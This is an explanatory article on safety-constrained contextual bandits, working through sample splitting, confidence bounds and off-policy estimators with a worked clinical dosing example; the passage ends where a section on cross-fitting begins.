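# Safety-constrained online learning in contextual bandits: sample splitting and what it guarantees

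## What does it mean for a contextual bandit to be safe?

A contextual bandit is a model of repeated decisions. A learner meets cases one at a time, sees some information about each case, picks one of several actions and observes the result, but doesn't see how the other actions would have turned out. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can learn about a machine only by paying to play it, and in the contextual version the gambler also gets a clue before each play. Companies use the model to choose advertisements and notifications, and trial statisticians use it to shift patients towards better treatments while results are still coming in.

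Many of these uses involve a second outcome that somebody wants to keep low. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) describe a company whose app notifications affect both how much customers use the app and the chance that they get tired of the notifications and opt out. In medicine the second outcome is usually a side effect. A safe contextual bandit pursues the first outcome while keeping the second within a limit. The learner has to estimate both from noisy data, and often it can get data on a risky action only by trying it.

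### One round, one policy, one example

In each round, the learner sees a *context* x, the information it has before acting, such as a patient's age or a user's device. It chooses an *action* a, then observes a *reward* to maximise and a *cost* to keep within the limit. A *policy* π assigns each context an action, or a probability π(a | x) for each action.

A small dosing problem makes these quantities concrete. A clinic treats two types of patient, A and B, who are equally common and whom a blood test tells apart. The reward is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not. The cost is 1 if the patient suffers a serious side effect ("harm" for short) and 0 otherwise. The clinic wants a harm rate of at most 0.20. These are the true rates, which the learner does not know:

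| Treatment | Reward | Harm, type A | Harm, type B | Harm, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Low dose | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| High dose | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.195 |

(For type A the high dose works more often than the low dose and also harms less often. That would be unusual for a real drug, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

Write r(x, a) and c(x, a) for the expected reward and expected cost of action a in context x. The expected reward V and expected cost C of a policy average these over the contexts that turn up and over the policy's own randomness:

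V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) r(X, a) ]

C(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) c(X, a) ]

The policy "high dose for everyone" has V = 0.70 and C = ½ · 0.15 + ½ · 0.24 = 0.195. The learner's problem is to maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ, where r and c are unknown and the clinic sets the limit τ, here 0.20. This inequality is the simplest form of the *safety constraint*. The *slack* of a policy below the limit is τ − C(π), which is 0.005 for high dose for everyone and 0.10 for the standard treatment.

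Different papers use different terms for the same problem. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), a method for learning policies from experiments at technology companies, uses "goal" and "guardrail" outcomes. In one example, the goal is user retention and the guardrail is the cost of sending text messages. *Policy learning under constraint* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) covers the medical version, where the two outcomes are a primary outcome and an adverse event.

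Because the learner sees only the outcome of the action it chooses, it has to *explore*, which means sometimes choosing actions whose value is still uncertain instead of the one that looks best so far. Suppose a learner at the clinic tries each treatment once and then always gives the one with the highest success rate so far. With probability 0.40 · 0.45 · 0.30, or about 5%, the standard treatment works on its first patient and both doses fail on theirs. The standard treatment's success rate then stays above zero and the doses' rates stay at zero, so the learner gives the standard treatment forever, even though it is the worst of the three.

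*Regret* measures what such mistakes cost. If π⋆ is the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint and πₜ is the policy in round t, then

Regret(T) = Σₜ [ V(π⋆) − V(πₜ) ], summed over rounds 1 to T.

A clinic that gives 1,000 patients the standard treatment loses 0.30 successful treatments per patient compared with giving everyone the high dose, so its regret is 300 successful treatments. It also keeps every patient well within the limit. Theorists usually ask for regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per patient shrinks towards zero.

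### What the limit applies to

A harm limit of "at most 0.20" can be read in more than one way, and the reading can change which policy is best. First, the limit could apply on average over contexts or to every context. If it applies on average, the clinic may give everyone the high dose, because the average harm rate of 0.195 is below 0.20. Type B patients then face a harm rate of 0.24, which the low rate among type A patients offsets in the average. If the limit has to hold for each type, only type A may get the high dose. The best deterministic policy then gives type B the low dose, which reduces the expected reward to 0.625 and the average harm to 0.165.

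In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) faced this choice with a Facebook system that set the upload quality of users' videos. Higher quality means larger files and more failed uploads. They argued that an overall limit on failures could make high-quality uploads less reliable while leaving low-quality uploads as reliable as before, so they set the limit for each upload. Medical statistics also has both forms. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues cite earlier work on average risk and on individual-level risk, and adopt the average themselves.

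The stricter form is harder to guarantee from data. Every patient contributes to the estimate of an average harm rate, but a limit for every context requires a separate estimate for each context. When contexts are lists of continuous measurements, hardly any context occurs twice. The learner must then assume a model that carries information from one patient to the next, and the guarantee can fail if that model is wrong.

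A randomised policy can meet the harm limit on average while giving most patients a treatment that exceeds it. Suppose the clinic gives type B patients the high dose with probability 5/7 and the standard treatment with probability 2/7. Before the draw, a type B patient's expected harm is exactly 0.20 and the expected reward is 0.614, more than the 0.55 of the low dose. After the draw, most of these patients face a harm rate of 0.24. Pacchiano and colleagues treat the two readings of the limit as separate problems. In the stricter one, the expected cost of the chosen action must stay below the limit, while in the looser one, only the average over the policy's randomness must. They motivate the looser reading by noting that the stricter one produces overly cautious strategies. Whether an acceptable average makes it acceptable to randomise treatment seems to be a question more for the clinic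 and its patients than for the theorist.

The limit can also apply in each round or over the whole run. Let cₜ be the expected cost in round t. A cumulative limit requires Σₜ (cₜ − τ) ≤ 0, so rounds below the limit can offset later rounds above it. Suppose 500 patients get the standard treatment, each 0.10 under the limit, for a total of 50 expected harms below it. The learner can then give 1,250 type B patients the high dose, each 0.04 over the limit, and still meet the cumulative limit. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) considers this offsetting inappropriate where the limit has to hold in every round. It sums max(0, cₜ − τ) instead, which counts any round below the limit as zero. By that measure the 1,250 patients amount to a violation of 50, whatever happened before. The paper also cuts off each round's regret at zero, because an unsafe policy may well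 have a higher reward than the best safe one, and the negative regret would otherwise improve the learner's score.

How much the choice between a cumulative and a per-round limit matters in practice depends on the problem. In 2019, Daulton and colleagues compared a cumulative and a per-round version of one algorithm on simulated problems with 100 actions. When the limit was loose, the cumulative version ended up breaking the per-round limit more than 40% of the time. The per-round version never broke it, but stayed so close to the existing policy that it earned much less reward.

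So far the limit has applied to expected cost. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) instead limit the realised cost, which is the cost each patient actually experiences, and require it to stay at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. They argue that an action can change the spread of outcomes as well as the mean. If harm is measured by a graded toxicity score instead of yes or no, with mean 0.18 and normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.10, the expected cost meets the limit of 0.20 but 42% of patients exceed it. With yes-or-no harm, both requirements limit the harm rate. A cost of 0 or 1 is below 0.20 exactly when no harm occurs, so the requirement on realised cost becomes a harm rate of at most δ. The standard treatment would not meet this requirement at δ = 0.05.

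Finally, the limit may be a fixed number or set relative to a *baseline policy*, one already accepted as safe. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues allow the probability of the adverse event to exceed its level without treatment by a margin α. If the clinic instead uses the standard treatment as the reference, with its harm rate of 0.10, and sets the margin at 0.10, the limit is again 0.20. If the standard treatment's harm rate were 0.14, the relative limit would rise to 0.24 and the high dose would become acceptable for type B, while the fixed limit would stay at 0.20. A relative limit also carries over any flaws in the baseline. Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that if the existing policy treats some users unfairly, a constraint relative to it perpetuates the unfairness.

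One large branch of the literature applies the comparison to reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) requires the learner's total expected reward to be, at all times, at least 1 − α of what the baseline policy would have earned. At the clinic, with α = 0.10, this means an average reward of at least 0.36. The high dose passes easily because the condition does not include harm. "Safe" in this branch means safe for the business that runs the learner, and such a guarantee does not ensure that a separate quantity, such as harm, stays within a limit.

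### The first patients

A learner without data cannot tell a safe action from an unsafe one. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) therefore state in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* that if the limit must hold in every round, including the first, the problem has no solution unless the learner knows a safe strategy beforehand. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for the same reason. Many applications already have a safe option. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) points to the production system in most industrial settings, and a clinic has its standard treatment.

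The baseline must also have slack, meaning that its harm rate is strictly below the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the clinic knows that the standard treatment has a harm rate of 0.10, but knows nothing about the high dose, which might harm every patient. If it gives the high dose with probability p, the expected harm is at worst 0.10 · (1 − p) + 1 · p, which is within the limit if p is at most 1/9. The clinic can therefore give the new dose to one patient in nine on average. As results come in and the worst plausible harm rate falls, that share can rise, reaching one in three when the worst case is 0.40. A baseline with a harm rate of exactly 0.20 would leave no room for this kind of exploration. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, also assumes a strictly safe policy in its bandit example, where the constraint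 is a minimum expected utility rather than a maximum expected harm.

This calculation relies on averaging over the lottery. If the expected cost of every chosen action must be below the limit, a baseline alone does not help the clinic, because it learns nothing about the high dose from patients on the standard treatment, however many there are. Pacchiano and colleagues make this point for actions that share no structure and conclude that the strict version of the problem has no solution there. It becomes solvable when the learner can move away from the safe action in small steps and use each step to learn about the next, as when cost depends linearly on a dose that can take any value.

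Dragazis and Pacchiano build a safe action into their model. Reward and cost both scale with a known function of the dose that is zero at dose zero, so giving no drug is always safe. Known bounds on the other quantities make a range of small doses safe as well. This model is convenient for toxicity caused only by the drug, but it does not suit an adverse event that also occurs in untreated patients, such as the one that Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues measure against the no-treatment rate.

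The alternative is to accept some risk. Gangrade and Saligrama distinguish *hard* enforcement, which with high probability allows no violation in any round, from *soft* enforcement, under which the total violation may grow, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Their soft bounds are of order √T after T rounds. Leaving constants aside, the total violation is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, or 0.1 and 0.01 per round. The average goes to zero, but early patients are not protected, and exploration is usually heaviest then. Kazerouni and colleagues describe the same problem in business, where a manager who sees losses in the first weeks will switch the learner off before it has had time to improve.

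The learner often has records from an earlier trial or from the baseline policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform, so a clinic can assess a new policy before any patient receives it. The records must include the actions that the new policy would take. Cho and colleagues assume that the experiment behind their data gave every treatment at least some fixed minimum probability in every context, so people in that experiment have already borne the risk of trying them.

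### Confidence bounds and tests

An observed harm rate can differ from the true rate by chance, whether the data come from records or from the learner's own rounds, so a safety decision must allow for sampling error. If ten type B patients get the high dose, there is a 56% chance that at most two are harmed, in which case the dose would appear to meet the limit even though its true harm rate exceeds it.

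An *upper confidence bound* is a number, calculated from the data, that lies above the observed harm rate by a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. A 95% upper bound is built to fall below the true harm rate in at most 5% of many repetitions of the same study. The learner can act on this bound instead of the observed rate. For a quantity that should be high, such as the reward, the learner can use a lower confidence bound, which lies below the observed value.

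A *one-sided test* uses the upper bound to decide whether a policy is safe. It treats the policy as unsafe unless the bound is at or below the limit. The test is called one-sided because only evidence of low harm counts. Its *error level* is the largest probability that it passes a policy that breaks the limit. With 100 patients, a limit of 0.20 and an error level of 5%, an exact calculation shows that the test should pass a policy if 13 or fewer patients come to harm. A policy whose true harm rate is just above 0.20 then passes about 4.7% of the time. The high dose in type B patients, with a harm rate of 0.24, passes less than 1% of the time.

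The test guards against passing an unsafe policy, but it often fails safe ones. The standard treatment, with its slack of 0.10, passes 88% of the time. The low dose is also safe but passes only about 12% of the time. High dose for everyone, the best policy under the average constraint, passes about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a policy right at the limit. The clinic would need roughly 17,000 patients to give it an even chance of passing. When a safe policy fails the test, the clinic stays with its baseline and gives up some reward, but nobody is put at additional risk.

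The 5% is the chance that an unsafe policy passes, not the chance that a policy that has passed is unsafe. If a clinic tests mostly unsafe policies, a large share of the few that pass will be unsafe. Some methods with a nominal 5% error rate also exceed it. The textbook normal approximation, with the spread estimated from the data, would pass a policy that harmed 14 of 100 patients, but a policy with a true harm rate of 0.20 will harm 14 or fewer 8% of the time. Cho and colleagues distinguish *finite-sample* guarantees, which hold at every sample size, from *asymptotic* ones, which hold in the limit of ever larger samples. They offer both because finite-sample bounds tend to be so wide that good policies fail.

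If a learner checks its data after each of hundreds of patients, a bound that holds with 95% probability at one planned check has more than a 5% chance of failing at least once. The learner needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all hold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence sets of Kazerouni and colleagues contain the unknown reward parameters in every round, however long the run. These sets are the basis of algorithms that keep every round safe.

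We measure the safety of a learner that adopts new policies by its *violation probability*, the probability that it adopts a policy that breaks the safety constraint. Suppose a clinic tests a policy on data from a hundred patients. A test at level 5% keeps the violation probability to at most 5% if the clinic fixed that single policy before looking at the data. If the clinic chose the policy because those same patients did well under it, part of the good record is luck and the 5% limit no longer holds. Sample splitting therefore uses one part of the data to propose a policy and another to test it.

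## Why and how is the data split between choosing a policy and testing it?

A learner could estimate the harm of each option and treat the estimates as exact. If its policy aims for the limit, this breaks the limit about half the time, however much data the learner has. Suppose the probability of harm from a drug is θ times the dose, with θ = 0.02 per milligram, and the limit τ is 0.20. The highest safe dose is τ/θ = 10 mg. The clinic does not know θ, and higher doses work better, so it goes as high as its estimate θ̂ allows and gives τ/θ̂. The true harm rate is then

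θ · (τ/θ̂) = τ · (θ/θ̂),

which exceeds the limit whenever θ̂ is below θ.

Suppose the clinic estimates θ from 100 patients who took 5 mg, each with a harm probability of 0.10. There is a 45% chance that fewer than ten are harmed, which leads the clinic to set the dose too high. If seven are harmed, the clinic estimates θ at 0.014, gives 14.3 mg and harms 29% of its later patients. With 10,000 patients, the typical overshoot would shrink to less than one percentage point, but the chance of an overshoot would still be close to 50%.

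The clinic can protect itself by dividing the limit by a 95% upper confidence bound on θ. If ten of the 100 patients come to harm, the bound is about 0.033 per milligram, so the dose is about 6 mg and its true harm rate is 0.12. The dose breaks the limit only if the bound is below θ, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The Thompson sampling algorithm of Daulton and colleagues has no such margin. In each round it draws one model at random, favouring models that fit the data so far, and uses that model both to pick the action with the highest reward and to check the constraint. The drawn model's estimate of harm can be too low as well as too high. Daulton and colleagues acknowledge that the check depends on the model's accuracy. They saw no extra violations in their simulations, and they expect the estimates to become accurate eventually if reward and constraint are correlated, but they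 do not quantify the risk in early rounds.

### Picking the winner

An upper bound is guaranteed only for a policy fixed in advance, but most learners compare many policies. Suppose a clinic tests 20 candidate policies at the 5% level, each on a separate group of patients, and all 20 have harm rates just above the 0.20 limit. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It would be 5% if the clinic had picked one policy before seeing any data and tested only that one.

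With 100 patients per group, the candidate that appears safest will typically have harmed 12 or 13 of them. On the next 100 patients it will harm about 20, like all the others. This *selection bias* also arises without formal tests, whenever a learner keeps the policies with low estimated harm.

In practice the candidates are usually tested on data from the same patients, so the tests are not independent and the 64% does not apply exactly. The chance of at least one wrong pass still cannot exceed the sum of the individual error levels, but that sum grows quickly with the number of candidates. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) show in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that if two policies are each tested at error level δ, a search that returns whichever passes can go wrong with probability up to 2δ. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, call this practice "hypothesis fishing"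 and warn that it inflates error rates far beyond the nominal level. The dosing clinic has nine deterministic policies, since each of two patient types can get any of three treatments. If it recorded ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, it would have 1,024 patient types and therefore 3¹⁰²⁴ policies.

The clinic could divide the error level by the number of policies and test each of the nine at 0.56%. This is valid, but with many policies the tests become so strict that few safe policies pass. Sample splitting avoids this correction by testing only one policy.

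### Split, propose, test

Suppose the clinic has run a trial with 2,500 patients, in which each patient had a one-third chance of each treatment. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the patients at random into a *proposal sample* of 500 and a *test sample* of 2,000.
2. Using only the proposal sample, estimate the reward and cost of each policy and predict which policies would pass the test. The *candidate policy* is the one with the highest estimated reward among those.
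3. Using only the test sample, estimate the candidate's expected cost and compute an upper confidence bound at error level δ.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at or below the limit. Otherwise keep the baseline policy.

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), an algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, follows these steps and also puts one fifth of the data in the proposal sample. If the candidate fails the test, HCPI returns "No Solution Found". When there is no safe fallback, a failed test leaves open which policy to use.

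Most of the data goes to the test because many safe candidates would fail with a small test sample. But if the proposal sample is too small, the clinic proposes poor candidates. Either problem lowers the reward, but neither changes the limit on the violation probability.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short. Call the proposal sample D₁ and the test sample D₂. The candidate π̂ depends on D₁ alone. Let U(π) be the upper bound that the clinic computes from D₂ for a policy π, and suppose that the bound is valid, so that for every policy fixed in advance

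Pr( U(π) < C(π) ) ≤ δ.

The clinic adopts an unsafe policy only if C(π̂) > τ and yet U(π̂) ≤ τ. Now hold D₁ fixed. The candidate is then one particular policy, and because D₂ is independent of D₁, the test patients tell the clinic as much about this policy as if it had written the policy down before the trial. If C(π̂) ≤ τ, no violation can occur. If C(π̂) > τ, the candidate passes only when U(π̂) ≤ τ < C(π̂), which means that the bound has failed. That has probability at most δ. So

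Pr( violation | D₁ ) ≤ δ

whatever the proposal sample turned out to be, and averaging over all possible proposal samples gives a violation probability of at most δ.

The number of policies does not appear anywhere in this argument, and neither does the method of choosing among them. The clinic can search 3¹⁰²⁴ policies with a neural network, or it can ask a senior doctor for a hunch. A bad method produces candidates that fail. The argument also gives a slightly stronger result, because a violation requires an unsafe candidate in the first place:

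Pr( violation ) ≤ δ · Pr( C(π̂) > τ ).

If a quarter of proposed policies are unsafe, a test at the 5% level accepts an unsafe policy in at most 1.25% of all proposals.

The proof assumes that the two samples are independent. A random split achieves this if patients are independent of each other, but if one patient contributes several visits, all of them belong in the same sample. Each test sample is also valid for only one test. If a clinic's candidate policy fails, and the clinic uses that result to look for a better one and tests it on the same 2,000 patients, it is again using its test data to choose a policy.

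The bound must also be valid for the patients whom the policy will treat. If next year's patients are frailer than those in the trial, the test has measured the wrong harm rate. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the assumption that future conditions match past ones. Its method estimates how a candidate policy would have performed at each point in the past, fits a trend through those estimates and tests the forecast instead of the average. This works only if performance changes smoothly and the learner's own actions do not cause the change.

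The baseline has to be safe, because the clinic falls back on it. If the limit is relative to the baseline, the clinic also has to estimate the baseline's harm, with some error. Chandak and colleagues, whose constraint is on reward, use half the error level for a lower bound on the candidate and half for an upper bound on the baseline. HCPI treats the baseline's value as known. Cho and colleagues criticised this in 2024 and estimate the difference between the two policies directly. If the candidate changes treatment only for type A patients, type B patients add no noise to the comparison.

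### Estimating harm from other treatments' data

In step 3 the clinic has to estimate the harm of a policy that it has never used. Only about a third of the test patients happened to get the treatment that the candidate would have chosen for them. The *inverse-propensity estimator* gives those patients extra weight. Write e(a | x) for the *propensity*, the probability that the trial gave treatment a to a patient with context x. For m test patients with contexts Xᵢ, treatments Aᵢ and costs Cᵢ, the estimate is

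Ĉ(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / e(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ] · Cᵢ.

In the clinic's trial, every propensity is 1/3. A patient whose treatment matches the candidate's choice counts three times, to represent similar patients who got other treatments, and the remaining patients count zero. The estimate is right on average because the trial assigns treatment a with probability e(a | x), and dividing by e(a | x) cancels that probability. If H is the number of test patients whose treatment matched the candidate's choice and who were harmed, the estimate is 3H/2,000. The candidate then passes an exact 5% test if H is at most 114, which corresponds to an estimated harm rate of 0.171.

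This estimator needs no model of how harm arises, but it does need the true propensities, and each treatment that the candidate might use in a context must have had some chance of occurring there. HCPI's paper notes that the estimate comes out too low when the data lack some of the new policy's actions. That error is on the safe side when estimating reward, as HCPI does, but dangerous when estimating harm, because a dose that nobody received has no recorded harm and looks perfectly safe. The clinic can avoid this by estimating the share of patients who do not come to harm and requiring a lower bound of at least 0.80, so that missing data count against the candidate. However, this makes the estimate noisier. For a policy with a harm rate of 0.165, the variance of each patient's contribution rises from 0.47 to 1.81.

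Small propensities cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a trial of 50 patients gave the high dose with probability 1/100. There is a 61% chance that nobody received it, in which case its estimated success rate is zero and it ranks below worse treatments. Thomas, Brunskill and Shayan Doroudi showed more generally that estimators of this kind can select the worse of two policies more often than not. Such errors reduce reward in the proposal step. In the test step, the bound has to allow for the few patients with very large weights. The finite-sample bound in *SNPL*, the 2025 method of Cho and colleagues, therefore contains a term proportional to 1 divided by the smallest propensity.

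The *doubly robust estimator* adds a model ĉ(x, a) that predicts the harm of each treatment in each context:

Ĉ(π) = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ) · [ ĉ(Xᵢ, a) + (1{Aᵢ = a} / e(a | Xᵢ)) · (Cᵢ − ĉ(Xᵢ, a)) ]

Here 1{Aᵢ = a} is 1 if patient i received treatment a and 0 otherwise. The estimator starts from the model's prediction for every patient and corrects it using the prediction errors for patients who received treatment a. In large samples it gives the right answer if either the propensities or the model is correct, hence the name. When the clinic knows the propensities from the trial design, a bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

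How much the model helps depends on how common the outcome is. For the policy "high dose for type A, low dose for type B", a perfect model reduces the variance of the reward estimate by 53%, because most patients respond to the treatment and the weights of zero and three add noise to each of those successes. It reduces the variance of the harm estimate by 12%, because harm is rare and most of the terms in that estimate are zero whatever their weights.

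The model must not be trained on the patients whose errors it corrects. Cho and colleagues divide the data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. The clinic could also fit ĉ on the proposal sample, which it has already used to choose the candidate.

Records from ordinary care are harder to use than trial data because the clinic must also estimate the propensities. Both estimators then require that the choice of treatment depended only on recorded information. If doctors gave the high dose to patients who looked robust and did not record that, the high dose will seem safer than it is. Splitting the sample does not remove this bias, because both parts contain it, so an unsafe candidate can pass far more than 5% of the time.

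### Proposing a policy that will pass

The candidate with the highest reward is often a bad one to propose. The table shows how five policies perform under the exact test with 2,000 patients. The last column gives the expected reward per patient after the test, using the baseline's reward of 0.40 whenever the candidate fails.

| Candidate | Reward | Harm | Chance of passing | Expected reward if proposed |
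|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dose for everyone | 0.70 | 0.195 | 8% | 0.42 |
| High for A, low for B | 0.625 | 0.165 | 67% | 0.55 |
| High for A, standard for B | 0.55 | 0.125 | over 99% | 0.55 |
| Low dose for everyone | 0.55 | 0.18 | 31% | 0.45 |
| Low for A, high for B | 0.625 | 0.21 | 1% | 0.40 |

Giving everyone the high dose is the best safe policy, but a clinic that proposes it will almost always end up with the standard treatment. The clinic does much better by proposing a policy with somewhat less reward and more slack in the safety constraint.

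The clinic does not know these numbers, so it has to predict the test from the proposal sample. It takes the estimated harm and its standard deviation σ̂ from the 500 proposal patients, but computes the margin for the 2,000 patients of the test:

predicted bound = Ĉ(π) + 1.645 · σ̂ / √2,000

HCPI uses this prediction to score policies during its search. If it predicts that a policy will pass, the score is the policy's estimated reward. Otherwise, the score is the policy's predicted bound, so the search moves towards policies that are closer to passing even when it predicts that none will pass.

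Selection bias still affects the choice of candidate, though it can no longer cause a violation. The search favours policies that looked good in the proposal sample by chance, so their predicted bounds are too optimistic and too many candidates fail the test. Thomas and colleagues found that with little data, HCPI tended to pick policies that were predicted to pass easily but then failed.

They dealt with this by keeping the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. The candidate is a mixture, α · π + (1 − α) · π₀, and cross-validation within the proposal sample selects α. If π₀ chooses an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture keeps that probability between 0.2 and 0.7. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, this reduced the data needed for a safe improvement from 900 runs to 400.

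A simpler remedy is to double the margin in the proposal step and leave the test as it is. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) does this in several algorithms. At the clinic, a policy would then need an estimated harm rate of at most about 0.15 in the proposal sample, rather than about 0.17 with the single margin. That usually rules out "high for A, low for B" and leaves "high for A, standard for B", which has about the same expected reward and hardly ever fails.

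### From reward to any kind of harm

The procedure comes from reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situations the learner meets later. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's reward from data collected under other policies. HCPI added the search for a new policy and the split of the data between choosing a policy and testing it. In reinforcement learning, each data point is a whole sequence of decisions, weighted by the product of the probability ratios at every step. A contextual bandit has only one step and one ratio, so its estimates are less noisy.

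HCPI can use any of three bounds. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The t-test treats the sample average as normally distributed. A bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times to see how much the average varies. The paper calls HCPI "safe" with the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" with the other two, because the assumptions behind those two are false but often reasonable. In 100,000 simulated samples from a skewed distribution, the concentration inequality never failed, although its nominal error level was 5%. The bootstrap failed about 5% of the time.

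The 2015 experiments were small by current standards. On Mountain Car, all three versions reached an optimal policy with 5,000 runs. Thomas and colleagues also tested a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive and keeps its old test data. The proof does not cover this version. It wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never did so on a grid-world task or in a digital marketing simulation based on a large company's data. These low rates do not show that reusing test data is harmless in general. The safety threshold was the initial policy's performance, so any candidate that improved on that policy was safe, and the test had few chances to wrongly approve one.

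The paper also incorrectly stated that the probability of adopting at least one unsafe policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, it reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Thomas added that the true probability may be lower, but that a tighter bound had not yet been shown.

HCPI could guard only against a fall in reward. The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues extended the approach to any undesirable outcome that a user can measure and named it the *Seldonian framework*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. If a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from data D, and g(π) is positive when a policy is unsafe, the framework requires

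Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For the clinic, g(π) is C(π) − τ, so this limits the violation probability to δ. The requirement applies to the algorithm, not to any single policy. Thomas and colleagues rejected two alternatives. One was to require that a given policy be safe with probability 95%, which they argue makes no sense because a policy is either safe or not. The other was to require 95% confidence in the safety of each policy on the list, but an algorithm that chooses from the list could then pick an unsafe one with probability up to δ times the number of policies.

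The framework calls algorithms "Seldonian" if their bounds hold exactly and "quasi-Seldonian" if their bounds are approximate. The clinic's exact test works only because every weight is zero or three. With unequal propensities, the clinic might use Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the terms lie in a known range. In the trial above, this would add a margin of 0.082, so the estimated harm rate would have to be at most 0.118. The policy "high for A, standard for B" would then pass about 30% of the time instead of almost always. A t-test would come close to the exact test, but its 5% error rate would only be approximate.

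The most relevant experiment in the 2019 paper simulated insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes. Although the reward function penalised low blood sugar, an ordinary algorithm that maximised the estimated reward often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm, which could propose a policy only if a test showed with high confidence that low blood sugar would not increase, never proposed such a harmful policy in 200 trials and found improvements with one to five months of data. Zero in 200 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, well within a 5% limit. The comparison also shows that a penalty in the objective does not replace a test, because the ordinary algorithm ignores the uncertainty in its estimates, as the clinic does when it divides the limit by θ̂.

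*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, by Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), brought the approach to contextual bandits. Their algorithm, RobinHood, lets users define fairness constraints, and they prove that its probability of returning an unfair policy is no higher than the user allows. They tested it on a tutoring system with real users, on loan approvals and on predictions of reoffending, and report rewards competitive with those of other bandit algorithms.

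*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) disputes that this carries over to larger problems, because RobinHood's black-box search is hard to apply to large datasets with many variables, and the guarantee can make the results overly conservative and severely reduce reward. The clinic could fix the first problem by using a better search, since the proof allows any method of proposing a candidate. The second is harder to fix, because the test has to leave a margin for sampling error, and the patients in the proposal sample don't help reduce that margin.

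## How can less data be lost to splitting?

Sample splitting uses each patient only once, either to choose a policy or to test it. Testing on half the data widens the confidence interval by a factor of √2. In the clinic's trial of 2,500 patients, the policy "high dose for type A, low dose for type B" has a true harm rate of 0.165, below the limit of 0.20. An exact 5% test on all 2,500 patients would pass this policy 76% of the time, but a test on 1,250 would pass it about half the time.

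Having less data also makes the proposal step less reliable. With all 2,500 patients, the clinic would wrongly rank "low dose for everyone" above this policy 0.3% of the time. That rises to 3% with 1,250 patients and 11% with 500. The rewards of these two policies differ by 0.075, and smaller differences are harder to detect.

### The split ratio

The best ratio depends on the slack of the policies worth adopting. The test sample a policy needs grows roughly with the inverse square of its slack, so a policy with half the slack needs about four times as many patients. The table shows how many test patients each policy needs for an 80% chance of passing the exact 5% test.

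| Policy | Slack | Test patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| High for A, standard for B | 0.075 | 540 |
| High for A, low for B | 0.035 | 2,700 |
| High dose for everyone | 0.005 | 137,000 |

If the clinic would accept "high for A, standard for B", it can test on 540 patients and use the other 1,960 to look for good policies. Testing "high for A, low for B" would take slightly more patients than the whole trial has, so most patients should go to the test. For "high dose for everyone", changing the split makes little difference, and the clinic should propose a different policy.

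The clinic doesn't know the slack in advance, but it can estimate it without invalidating the proof. It can start with a proposal sample of 300 patients, use them to estimate the slack of the promising policies, and move more patients into the proposal sample if the test needs fewer than remain. This decision uses only data from patients already in the proposal sample, so the test on the remaining patients is still valid. The clinic must not try several ratios and keep the one whose test passes.

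Cho and colleagues kept HCPI's 20% proposal sample for CSPI-MT in 2024, because a larger one would reduce the test's power too much. A small test sample also makes bounds that are valid only in large samples less reliable. In their 2025 experiments on text-message data, Cho and colleagues tried a split that left a quarter of the data for the test. With at most 500 observations in total, up to 44% of the policies that passed broke a constraint, although the nominal error level was 10%. The 44% counts only policies that passed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%. Cho and colleagues nevertheless attributed the high share to the large-sample approximation.

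### Letting the halves swap roles

In *cross-fitting*, the clinic proposes a policy π̂₁ from one half of the data and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves to propose and test a second policy, π̂₂. The doubly robust estimator also uses cross-fitting to train its model of harm, but it evaluates a single fixed policy, whereas π̂₁ and π̂₂ may differ.

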